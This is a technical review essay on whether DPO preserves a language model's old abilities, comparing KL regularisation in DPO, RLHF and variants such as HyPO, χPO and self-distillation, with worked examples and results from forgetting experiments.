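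The forward KL has no useful limit either, as Song and colleagues show in an appendix. In their example, the reference model gives one response probability 1/n⁴, and the implicit reward for that response is too high by n, while all other rewards are exact. The mean squared error is n²/n⁴ = 1/n², which shrinks as n grows, but the forward KL grows roughly as n/β − 4 log n. With n = 10, β = 0.1 and equal true rewards, the mean squared error is 0.01 and the forward KL is about 91 nats. The reference model gives the misjudged response a probability of one in 10,000, so a dataset with a handful of responses per prompt would almost never include it.

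Online RLHF avoids the problem if the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′, which is realistic because developers often clip or normalise rewards. Song and colleagues prove that the reverse KL of the best policy for such a reward model is at most 2R′/β, the reward-range bound from the previous section. The same bound holds for any policy that scores at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective, because its KL penalty can't exceed its gain in reward, which is at most 2R′. The corresponding condition for DPO would be a limit on β log(π_new/π_ref) for every possible response, but training on pairs doesn't impose one. Because its reverse KL is limited, RLHF is guaranteed to come close to the best policy with only local coverage, whereas DPO needs global coverage for that guarantee.

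These theorems prove that some policies that fit the data are bad, but not how often gradient descent finds one, so the measured distances matter too. Song and colleagues added the missing term to DPO and called the variant Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on recorded pairs, then samples fresh responses from the current model and penalises their log-ratio to the reference model. The fresh responses need no preference labels. Song and colleagues trained two small Pythia models to summarise online posts, with β = 0.05 and three random seeds, and asked GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

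| Model size | Method | Reverse KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model had moved by at least 1.3 nats per token. RLHF might have allowed this much movement too, because with β = 0.05 a reward range of about 3.5 is enough to raise the theoretical limit to 69 nats. The comparison with HyPO is more informative. HyPO's extra term cut the KL by 40% and 29% while the win rate rose, so much of DPO's movement was unnecessary for winning comparisons. When training continued for five epochs (passes through the data), HyPO again kept the larger model closer to the reference. However, a run took four to five hours with HyPO, compared with one to two with DPO.

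Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that even where a KL penalty applies, it is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, in which a model gets worse because it exploits errors in the learned reward. KL measures a change in probability only by its logarithm. With a reverse KL of 10 nats, a model can give one response 10% of the time even if the reference model gave it e¹⁰⁰ times less often, and the reward estimate for such a response is unlikely to be accurate.

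Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. DPO computes log z from the ratio z = π_new/π_ref, and χPO computes z + log z instead. This corresponds to adding a χ² penalty, which grows with the ratio itself. Ignoring the normalising constant, with a reward of 10β, DPO can multiply a response's probability by about 22,000, but χPO by only about 8. They prove that the amount of data χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For DPO, such guarantees generally depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

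The z that χPO adds to log z matters mostly when z is large. When z is close to zero, z + log z is almost the same as log z, so χPO does very little to stop an old response from disappearing. A forward KL penalty, which rewards the new model for keeping probability on samples from the reference model, would do more, and several groups have added one to DPO. In the three-response example, it would heavily penalise the disappearance of C. Huang and colleagues prove that a forward KL penalty does not generally give the protection against overoptimisation that χPO gives, but preventing overoptimisation is a different purpose from preserving what the old model could do.

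### Pairs with a certain winner

Coverage concerns responses missing from the pairs, but DPO can also lose its KL penalty on responses the pairs include. The two-response example in the previous section showed this for a judge who always prefers the same response.

RLHF usually avoids this problem because it trains the reward model and the policy in separate stages, even though a reward model that fitted such data perfectly would also need an infinite difference in reward. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' explanation that removing the learned reward model also removes an important source of regularisation. Suppose the reward model stops training with a difference of 4 between two responses. With β = 0.1, the best policy then has a margin of 40 nats, and widening it during further reinforcement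 learning would not improve the objective. In DPO, the same training run fits the reward and changes the policy, so a better fit always means a wider margin.

One remedy is to change the labels. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe DPO as a classifier that learns to assign the chosen response a probability of 100%. If the target is 90% instead, the ordinary logistic loss reaches its minimum at βu = log 9, a margin of 22 nats for β = 0.1. They point out that this softer target is enough to keep the KL penalty from vanishing, and that IPO, the squared loss proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, works for the same reason.

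*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* credits IPO's squared loss with ensuring regularisation towards the reference model, because it discourages the log-ratios between pairs of responses from drifting. But Song and colleagues prove that IPO can have an infinite reverse KL too, even at the exact minimum of its loss. Both claims are correct, but they concern different quantities. The squared loss fixes the ratio of the two responses in a pair and leaves the probabilities of all other responses unconstrained.

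Experiments with IPO suggest the omission matters. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), models learned commonsense and mathematics tasks by SFT, then trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. Models trained with DPO or IPO lost a significant part of their accuracy on HellaSwag, GSM8K and MATH, three benchmarks unrelated to the preference data. Models trained with a method that has a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model kept their accuracy. The paper attributes the loss to failed KL regularisation. This fits the theory, although a drop in accuracy alone can't show how far a model has moved from the reference.

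### Why the chosen response can lose probability

DPO training often makes the chosen response less likely. The loss permits this because it falls whenever the rejected response loses probability faster than the chosen one.

Asadi and colleagues attribute the problem to too few constraints, since each pair gives one equation for two unknown probabilities. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. With β = 1 and a target of 10 to 1, training should multiply the ratio of these probabilities by ten, from 2 to 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints the last number as 0.0002, which would give a ratio of only 5.) The second solution makes the chosen response twenty times less likely than before training, yet its loss is just as low. The two probabilities can't add up to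 more than one, which limits how far they can rise, but they can fall together towards zero.

In a later paper, *C2-DPO*, the same group (Asadi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can derive the DPO loss from a problem whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The usual derivation, with a penalty over all responses, gives the same loss, so we can't tell from the loss alone which penalty we are getting. They also prove that both the chosen and the rejected response tend to become less likely under the best policy for this alternative problem.

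A short calculation shows how this can happen. For each response y in the data, let the objective be π(y)r(y) − β π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], and let all other responses carry neither reward nor penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β − 1)

provided that these probabilities add up to less than one. The −1 is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels in the margin, just as log Z(x) does in the standard derivation, so the comparison between them leads to the DPO loss. But if β = 0.1 and the rewards are 0.05 and 0, the chosen response falls to 61% of its old probability and the rejected one to 37%. The rest goes to responses outside the data, where moving it costs nothing.

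*Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports this shift in experiments. When the chosen and rejected probabilities fell together, probability moved to responses unlike those in the training data. The paper also finds that the rejected response can dominate the optimisation. This can happen because the margin depends on log probabilities. Taking 0.001 from a response with probability 0.002 widens the margin by 0.69 nats, while adding 0.001 to a response with probability 0.1 widens it by only 0.01.

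Another reason is that the chosen and rejected answers can share content. A rejected answer to a mathematics problem may contain several correct steps before its mistake, and the chosen answer may contain the same steps. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO* that standard DPO penalises every token of the rejected answer, including the correct ones. Since the same weights produce both answers, lowering the probability of the correct steps in one can also lower it in the other.

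A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always harmful. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best response is missing from the data. Three responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the model can only tilt its probabilities steadily along this scale. The pairs compare only the two weaker responses, but training on them shifts probability up the scale and so raises the third response as well. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the best response ends up with 99%, while the response with reward 5.5 falls from 33% to 1% even though it won the comparisons. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the missing response the worst one, but the conclusion follows once they are swapped.)

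They tested the idea with 100 artificial responses described by 16 shared features. The training pairs covered 50 responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response. They then removed the shared features, so no response carried information about another, and trained DPO on pairs from half of 500 responses. Probability again moved to unseen responses, but without shared features there was no reason to expect these to be good.

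The strongest reply to the coverage results is that real networks generalise between responses, so they can behave sensibly on text that the pairs never contained. But this protects only partly against forgetting, because generalisation shifts the probabilities of unseen responses along with those of seen ones, perhaps in a useful direction, while a KL penalty would hold them near their old values. In the example with rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, DPO generalises perfectly and the forward KL is still 3.4 nats.

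### A condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the best RLHF policy gives every chosen response a higher probability than its rejected partner. They argue that if the reference model favours a rejected response too strongly, this condition fails and DPO optimises a fundamentally different objective.

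A simple counterexample shows that the "only if" is wrong. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.99, the chosen response has a reward advantage of 1, and β = 1. The best RLHF policy multiplies the odds by e, which raises the chosen response's probability to 0.027. This policy still favours the rejected response, so the condition fails. Judges pick the chosen response 73% of the time, so the DPO loss is smallest at a margin of 1 nat, which gives the same policy. The algebra behind DPO uses differences in log-odds and works whichever response the final model favours.

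Yang and colleagues are right that a model can lower its DPO loss while still preferring the rejected response, and this happens often. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a version of Mistral 7B, an open language model, with β = 0.1. Its implicit reward ranked 72% of new pairs correctly, but its own probabilities favoured the better response in only 49.5%. This shows how much of the old model's ranking survives at an ordinary β, but it doesn't measure coverage or limit the KL.

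### What β does in practice

DPO-trained models rarely end up at the extremes the loss permits. Training starts at the old model, usually lasts one to three epochs, and stops at a finite margin. Within such a run, β makes a large difference, as Liu and colleagues found when they trained two models on 64,000 preference pairs. The scores below are length-corrected results from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers.

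| β | Mistral 7B score | Tulu 2 7B score | Pairs ranked correctly by Mistral's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate | 70.4% |

Lowering β improved results up to a point, then made them sharply worse. At 0.005, Mistral ranked more pairs correctly than at any other setting, but its answers were worse than at 0.1, and Tulu's output broke down completely. Liu and colleagues also compared token probabilities before and after training Mistral. Most tokens became less likely, and a smaller β increased the share of tokens whose probabilities changed a lot. So β does restrain how far the model changes, at least over a run of this length. But a developer can't derive a safe value from the formula, since the best β differed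 between two models of the same size trained on the same data.

Dutulescu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. They trained it for one epoch on about 209,000 pairs, with seven values of β from 0.2 to 0.002, and tested it on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Standard DPO did best at around β = 0.02 and got rapidly worse below that. At 0.002 it had lost almost all its performance, in all four areas. These are general abilities, so the result is closer to a measurement of forgetting than a chatbot score is. The exact threshold may depend on their learning rate, which was five times the one they used for DPO in their main comparison. (β also scales the gradient, so the sweep changes more than the nominal KL penalty.)

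One of their control experiments suggests that standard DPO collapses at a low β because it puts too much weight on the rejected response. Their method, GAW-PO, gives less weight to rejected tokens that resemble preferred behaviour. To test whether the choice of tokens mattered, they also trained a model with the same weight, 0.489, on every rejected token. With β = 0.002, where standard DPO collapsed, this version averaged 45.7% on the benchmarks, compared with 39.9% before preference training and 47.8% for GAW-PO.

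Choosing the tokens carefully therefore added about two points, and most of the recovery came from reducing the weight on the rejected side. That change also discourages the model from making both responses less likely together. If both become ten times less likely, the ordinary DPO margin stays the same. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected response, the margin shrinks by 0.511 × 2.3, or about 1.2 nats, and the loss rises. Dutulescu and colleagues did not report the KL for these runs, so the recovered models may have moved just as far from the old one, but in a less destructive direction.

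## In what sense is DPO a form of knowledge distillation?

Distillation needs a teacher, so whether DPO counts as distillation depends on which model we treat as the teacher. Truong and colleagues choose the old model, the only choice under which DPO would protect old abilities in the way that Li and Hoiem's penalty does. Other researchers have described DPO or its variants as learning from the old model reweighted by reward, from a separate reward model, or from a stronger language model that labels the preference pairs. These descriptions fit the mathematics better, but none of them uses the unchanged old model as the teacher.

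### The old model as teacher

When Truong and colleagues call DPO a generalised distillation, they mean that it keeps distillation's pull towards the old model and adds a preference for some responses over others. The loss does contain two such parts. For any margin u,

log(1 + exp(−βu)) = log[2 cosh(βu/2)] − βu/2

The cosh term is smallest at u = 0, where the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are the same as in the old model, and it rises when the odds move in either direction. In the earlier example with two responses and an old model that gives each a probability of 0.5, the forward KL was log cosh(u/2). With β = 1, the cosh term is therefore the forward KL plus log 2, so the DPO loss on such a pair includes a distillation penalty.

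The other term, −βu/2, causes the trouble because it rewards a wider margin without limit, pushing the margin outward with a constant force of β/2. The cosh term pulls it back with a force of (β/2) tanh(βu/2), which approaches β/2 but never reaches it. The table compares these forces with that of a distillation penalty of weight 1 in the same example, for β = 0.1.

| Margin u (nats) | Distillation's pull back | DPO's pull back | DPO's push outward | DPO's net push |
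|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.038 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.0007 |

A distillation penalty is at its minimum when the new model is identical to the old one, so its gradient there is zero. DPO starts from that same point with a weight of β/2 on every preference pair, so its first step moves the model away from the old one unless the pairs' gradients cancel out.

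Li and Hoiem's full loss also moves the model at the first step, since it includes a classification loss for the new task. But they give the penalty its own weight, so a developer who sees too much forgetting can increase that weight until the pull is stronger than the push. In DPO, β multiplies both the push and the pull. Raising β brings the pull close to the push at a smaller margin, but the push remains stronger as long as the chosen response always wins.

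The old model also supplies much less information to DPO than a teacher supplies in distillation. For a 100-token answer and a 32,000-token vocabulary, token-level distillation can use 3.2 million of the old model's probabilities, one for each possible token at each position. DPO uses one number per pair of responses, the old model's log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes this number as a constant offset for each example. An old model that gave the chosen and rejected responses probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 has the same offset, log 2, as one that gave them 0.0004 and 0.0002, even though the two models would behave very differently.

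The offset also works differently from a teacher's probability. Yang and colleagues show that DPO amounts to a soft ranking loss that pushes the new model's log-odds above a threshold set by the old model's log-odds. The threshold is negative if the old model favours the rejected response. In distillation, the old model's value is a target, and the loss penalises both overshooting and undershooting it.

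*CTPD* (2026), which develops a way to distil preferences between models with different vocabularies, treats the reference model as a way to weight the training pairs. This describes the gradient accurately, but in continual learning the reference model is also the starting point, so all pairs have equal weight at the first step. The old model's log-odds affect that step only because training starts from its parameters.

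### The old model reweighted by reward

When judges disagree and prefer A with probability p, the average push falls to (2p − 1)β/2, and the pull can match it at a finite margin. The margin then settles at its value under π*, the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, so π* is a better candidate for the teacher.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets π* as a Bayesian posterior. The old model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence supplied by the reward, and π* is proportional to their product. As in the derivation of DPO, maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*). In this sense, RLHF is exactly a distillation of π*, although nobody has to build π* as a separate network. The paper distinguishes this divergence from the KL penalty in the objective, which measures the distance to the old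 model.

The old model can be far from the target. In the earlier example, where the old model gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and B's reward is higher by 1, the old model is 0.095 nats from the target with β = 1 and 6.4 nats from it with β = 0.1. A student that stayed identical to the old model would therefore match the teacher poorly when β = 0.1.

The target preserves the old model's relative odds between responses with equal rewards. One of Korbak and colleagues' examples is a dialogue system that must never curse. The target gives every response containing a curse a probability of zero and multiplies the probabilities of all the others by the same factor. If the old model cursed in 1% of its responses, that factor is only about 1.01. The forward KL is still infinite, because the target gives zero probability to responses the old model sometimes produced. If the reward treats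 all responses to an old prompt equally, the target for that prompt is the old model itself. But DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the trained model may not preserve these odds for prompts and responses outside that set.

DPO approaches the same target by a different route. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, study a generalised version that draws K responses from the old model for each prompt. A reward model scores them, the scores become target probabilities, and training fits the new model's log-ratios to those probabilities. As K goes to infinity, they prove, the gradient becomes that of KL(π*‖π_new). RLHF minimises KL(π_new‖π*) instead. (With DPO's usual settings, the student in this result is a blend proportional to π_new^β π_old^(1−β), and the target changes to match, but the exact solution is the same.)

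Ordinary distillation uses the same order of arguments, with the teacher first, so DPO resembles it in more than name. But the resemblance depends on conditions that ordinary DPO only partly meets. DPO compares two responses per prompt and usually has a single hard label instead of target probabilities, though Rafailov and colleagues do recommend sampling both responses from the reference model.

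If a model can represent π* exactly, minimising the KL divergence in either direction gives π*. If it can't, minimising KL(π*‖π_new) is mode-covering and minimising KL(π_new‖π*) is mode-seeking. Ji and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They compared DPO with their own method, EXO, which minimises KL(π_new‖π*). On 256 continuations of one prompt, DPO gave too much probability to text that the old model rarely produced, while EXO fitted the likely text better. In a summarisation test, GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to those of the starting model 83% of the time, compared with 57% for DPO. Covering rare responses might help a model keep old abilities, but they tested reward and quality, not whether the model kept those abilities.

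### A reward model as teacher

For a single pair, the part of the DPO loss that training can remove is exactly the KL divergence from the judge's choice probabilities to those the new model predicts through βu. DPO therefore distils the judge into the new model, and the old model only sets the baseline for the margin.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, make this explicit by putting a trained reward model in the judge's place. They first fit the reward model to the preference data, then use it to score both responses in each pair, and finally minimise the average of

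[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βu]²

where u is now the margin of y₁ over y₂. The pairs need no preference labels, and log Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO. If the reward model gives the responses scores of 4 and 1, and β = 0.1, the loss is zero at a margin of 30 nats. At 20 nats the loss is 1 and training widens the margin; at 40 nats it is also 1, and training narrows it.

A reward model outputs finite numbers, so every pair has a finite target. The method therefore avoids the infinite implicit rewards that DPO approaches when one response always wins. It still needs broad data. Fisch and colleagues prove that it reaches the best RLHF policy if the pairs can include every possible response to every prompt.

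They tested the method on summaries, using training sets in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the comparisons. The distilled models earned more reward than DPO when the longer summary won half the comparisons or fewer. This was the harder condition because the reward model used for evaluation gave longer summaries higher scores. On a dataset of helpful answers without such a bias, the gain was small, with an ensemble version beating the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, against 64.2% for DPO. These results concern robustness to biased preferences. A reward model contains no information about what the language model could do before training, except where the two happen to agree.

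Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version of DPO, which bears more directly on forgetting:

DPO loss + γ KL(π_old‖π_new)

The added term is the forward KL that distillation penalties minimise, with its own weight γ. In the two-response example with β = 0.1 and a judge who always prefers A, the margin now settles at 29 nats and the forward KL at 14 nats if γ = 0.01. With γ = 0.1, they settle at 2.7 and 0.7 nats. The term would be unnecessary if the DPO loss already limited the forward KL. However, *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* remarks that developers rarely use forward KL penalties at scale, because of their instability and variance. In the summarisation tests, pessimistic DPO did not improve reward over the methods that distilled a reward model.

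### A stronger model as judge

In work on chatbots, "distilled DPO" usually just means running ordinary DPO on another model's preferences. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used it in *Zephyr* to train a chat model from Mistral 7B. They started with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the preference stage, they used 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four different models, and GPT-4 scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. They then ran DPO with the student's own SFT version as the reference model and β = 0.1.

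GPT-4 is the teacher here, but its output probabilities never enter the loss. The student gets only GPT-4's choice of the better of two answers, which is at most one bit per pair, and the answers come from a mixture of models. This was enough to improve the student's chat ability on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10. One epoch of DPO raised the score from 6.64 to 7.00, while training instead for another epoch of SFT on only the best answers lowered it to 6.19. So comparing the best answer with a worse one helped in a way that imitating the best answer did not, although GPT-4 supplied both the preferences and the grades.

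Tunstall and colleagues did not sample from the student during preference training, and after one epoch it ranked every training pair correctly. After that, the loss could fall only if the margins widened. They still got their strongest model after three epochs, which shows that wide margins need not harm chat performance. This result is little evidence of whether the student kept its other abilities.

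The student's old policy enters this procedure only through the reference model, and some distillation methods remove even that. *daDPO* (2025) considers pairs in which a teacher's answer beats the student's, and examines the case where the teacher also replaces the reference model. The KL penalty then draws the student towards the teacher, and the paper notes that the student is no longer constrained to its old policy. *CTPD* also uses the teacher as the reference. Both are distillation in a full sense, since the teacher's probabilities enter the loss, but both would be poor at preserving knowledge that the student has and the teacher lacks.

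Truong and colleagues use data closest to this kind of distillation, although they describe the dataset's answers as "well-retained" and the language model's flawed alternatives as "forgotten". When their model reaches finance, the last of five subjects in one benchmark, its preference pairs are all about finance. Learning to prefer correct financial answers may be useful, but it doesn't directly train the model to remember how to read satellite images, the first subject.

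### Pairs that would hold the old model in place

To preserve old behaviour, DPO would need preference pairs that cover old prompts and mark the old model's answers as better than those of a model that has drifted. Suppose that on an old prompt the old model gave a good answer a probability of 0.9 and a bad one 0.1, and that training on a new task has reversed these probabilities. The margin of good over bad, relative to the old model, is now −4.4 nats. With β = 0.1, the loss on this pair is 0.94, well above log 2, and its gradient moves the odds back towards the good answer.

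This requires stored prompts or a way to generate similar ones. It also requires drifted answers, which don't exist when training on the new task begins because the new model is still identical to the old one. A developer would have to collect the drifted answers during training or from an earlier trial run.

Even then, DPO wouldn't stop at the old odds. When the good answer is back at 0.9, the pair still has a weight of 0.05, and training continues to push the bad answer below its old probability. That may be useful if the answer is wrong, but it doesn't preserve the old odds. To keep them, one could label the pair as a tie, counting each answer as the winner half the time. The push away from the old odds then cancels, leaving only the cosh term, which has its minimum there. Using such ties on many pairs of responses to old prompts would make DPO behave much like a distillation penalty,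 but those pairs would no longer express a preference.

Some uses of DPO do the reverse. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the chosen answers come from an SFT dataset and the rejected answers from the previous version of the model. The loss pushes the new model away from the old one's answers, even though the old model is also the reference. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) tried to stabilise this method with an extra KL penalty towards the original base model. They show that this is equivalent to using a geometric mixture of the base model and the previous version as the reference. In their tests with a two-billion-parameter model, the penalty helped on some tasks.

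### Self-distillation with a demonstration

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use the same language model as both teacher and student, but with different prompts. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also includes an expert demonstration of a good response and an instruction to answer in its own way. These demonstrations are the kind of data that SFT uses.

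The student writes an answer, and the teacher assigns probabilities to every possible next token at each position in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The formal loss is KL(student‖teacher), averaged over the student's own answers, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that reversing the arguments at the token level worked best. The gradient treats the teacher as fixed, but between steps the teacher's weights follow a moving average of the student's. Unlike DPO, this method therefore does not keep a frozen copy of the old model.

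Its claim to stay near the old model rests on how little the demonstration changes the teacher. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right tool call in 42% of cases without a demonstration and in 100% with one. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the base model, while a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations was 1.26 nats away. (The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, since the demonstration contains a correct response, but they read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them.)

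Shenfeld and colleagues connect their teacher to π*, the old model reweighted by reward. They assume that a model that has seen a demonstration behaves roughly like the best policy under a KL penalty, and the change in a response's log-probability then serves as its reward. So the student, like one trained with DPO, has a nonzero gradient at the first step. But its target is a specific distribution, and the gradient is zero once it matches the teacher. The teacher also gives it full probabilities on the answers it currently tends to write, where DPO's fixed pairs may provide no signal. However, the 0.68 nats describe the teacher before training, and a teacher that follows the student's weights can drift along with it, so how much the trained student forgets has to be measured by experiment.

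## Does staying close in KL preserve old skills?

Staying close to the starting model in KL usually helps preserve old skills, but it guarantees little unless the new model stays close on prompts from the old tasks. When researchers train one model many times on a new task, the runs that end closer to the starting model in KL tend to forget less. However, most training methods, including DPO, use only prompts from the new task, and a model with a small KL on those prompts can still change a lot on others.

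### KL as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, an earlier paper from the self-distillation group, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on four tasks. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained the robot-control model OpenVLA 7B to pick up a can in simulation. For the language models they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt from the current model, scores them and makes the above-average ones more likely. Each answer scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured the language models' forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and coding.

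Dozens of runs with different settings showed the best trade-off each method could reach between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of the old ones, while SFT improved it but weakened the others. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in the old skills. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under SFT.

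To find a variable that explained the difference, they built a toy task on which they could train a network to convergence. A three-layer network first learned to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd and to recognise items of clothing, using 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. It answered the parity question by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it further on parity alone, in about 500 runs per method, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

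This task has many perfect solutions at different distances from the old network. Suppose the old network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.2 when shown an even digit. A new network that does the same has perfect accuracy and a forward KL of zero. Another new network might give the label 0 a probability of 0.96 and the other four even labels 0.01 each. It is just as accurate, but its forward KL is 2.08 nats.

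Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting on clothing images against the forward KL on digit images, and the SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell along a single curve. To compare the forward KL with other possible predictors of forgetting, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve to each and computed R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Quantity | R² in the toy task |
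|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (best of three measures) | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (better of two measures) | 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues write that none of the other measures approached the forward KL, but in their table the reverse KL comes very close. The table is therefore better evidence for measuring changes in output than for preferring one direction of KL. In the language models, the forward KL gave an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

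Longer or more aggressive training could produce this correlation by increasing both KL and forgetting. The most convincing test therefore keeps SFT and changes only the labels. For each digit image, the test takes the old network's probabilities, removes the labels with the wrong parity, rescales the rest to add up to one and draws training labels from the result. This "oracle" distribution is the closest to the old network of all the perfectly accurate ones. (The paper defines the oracle by a forward KL that is infinite whenever the old network gives a wrong label any probability, but the reverse KL gives the same labels and stays finite.) SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting. So SFT can preserve old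 skills well if its training answers are close to what the old model would have produced.

They don't know why a larger shift on new-task prompts damages unrelated skills, and they haven't tested the relation on frontier models.

One starting model can also lose more of its old skills than another at the same KL. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with ordinary GRPO and with their own method, FRPO. Both resulting models scored 73.0% on the MATH500 benchmark. They then fine-tuned both models in the same way on 25,000 coding examples. The GRPO model fell to 42.3% on MATH500, but the FRPO model fell only to 64.5%. Their coding scores were almost equal.

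FRPO penalises low-scoring answers more heavily than a plain average of the rewards would, which leaves fewer bad answers for later training to make more likely. Suppose all of one model's answers to a prompt earn a reward of 0.7, while another model's answers earn 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Moving probability among the first model's answers can't change its average reward, but a reverse KL of 0.09 nats can lower the second model's average to 0.5. When Sabbaghi and colleagues tracked reward and KL in separate experiments on safety training, the GRPO model scored highest at small KLs but fell below FRPO models as the KL grew.

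### An offline preference loss

Reinforcement learning might produce a smaller KL than SFT because it trains on the model's own answers, because it learns from incorrect answers as well as correct ones, or both. To separate these two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
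| The model in training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples from the current model and raises the probability of the correct answers. SimPO is a preference loss, which they used in the form

−log σ(log π_new(y⁺|x) − log π_new(y⁻|x) − 1)

SimPO's chosen responses were the SFT answers, and its rejected responses were wrong answers from another model. SimPO behaved much like SFT, while 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO. At the same chemistry accuracy, the two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, had a much smaller KL divergence from the base model than SFT and SimPO did.

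SimPO is the closest of the four to DPO, but it has no reference model. DPO with β = 1 would subtract the old model's log-odds for each pair, whereas SimPO subtracts 1 for every pair. SimPO therefore starts with a weight of only 0.018 on a pair where the old model prefers the chosen response by 5 nats, and 0.998 where it prefers the rejected response by 5 nats. DPO starts with the same weight on both. The experiment shows that training with an offline preference loss can cause as much forgetting as SFT, and that learning from rejected answers doesn't prevent this. It doesn't test whether DPO's reference term would have helped.

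### Which prompts the KL must cover

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on new-task prompts because nobody can list everything a language model could do before. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a guarantee that requires the KL on the old task instead. If rewards on the old task differ by at most B, then

|change in average old-task reward| ≤ B √(KL/2)

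where KL is the forward KL for whole responses, averaged over the old task's prompts. The average reward can change by at most B times the total variation between the old and new models, and Pinsker's inequality, used here in the correct direction, turns this into a bound in terms of KL.

The guarantee holds for any model, but it is useful only at very small distances. If the reward is accuracy, B is 1, and the bound limits the loss to ten percentage points only when the forward KL is at most 0.02 nats. For a 100-token answer, that is 0.0002 nats per token. At 2 nats, the bound allows a loss of 100 points. A model can move much further without forgetting anything, for example by rewording its correct answers.

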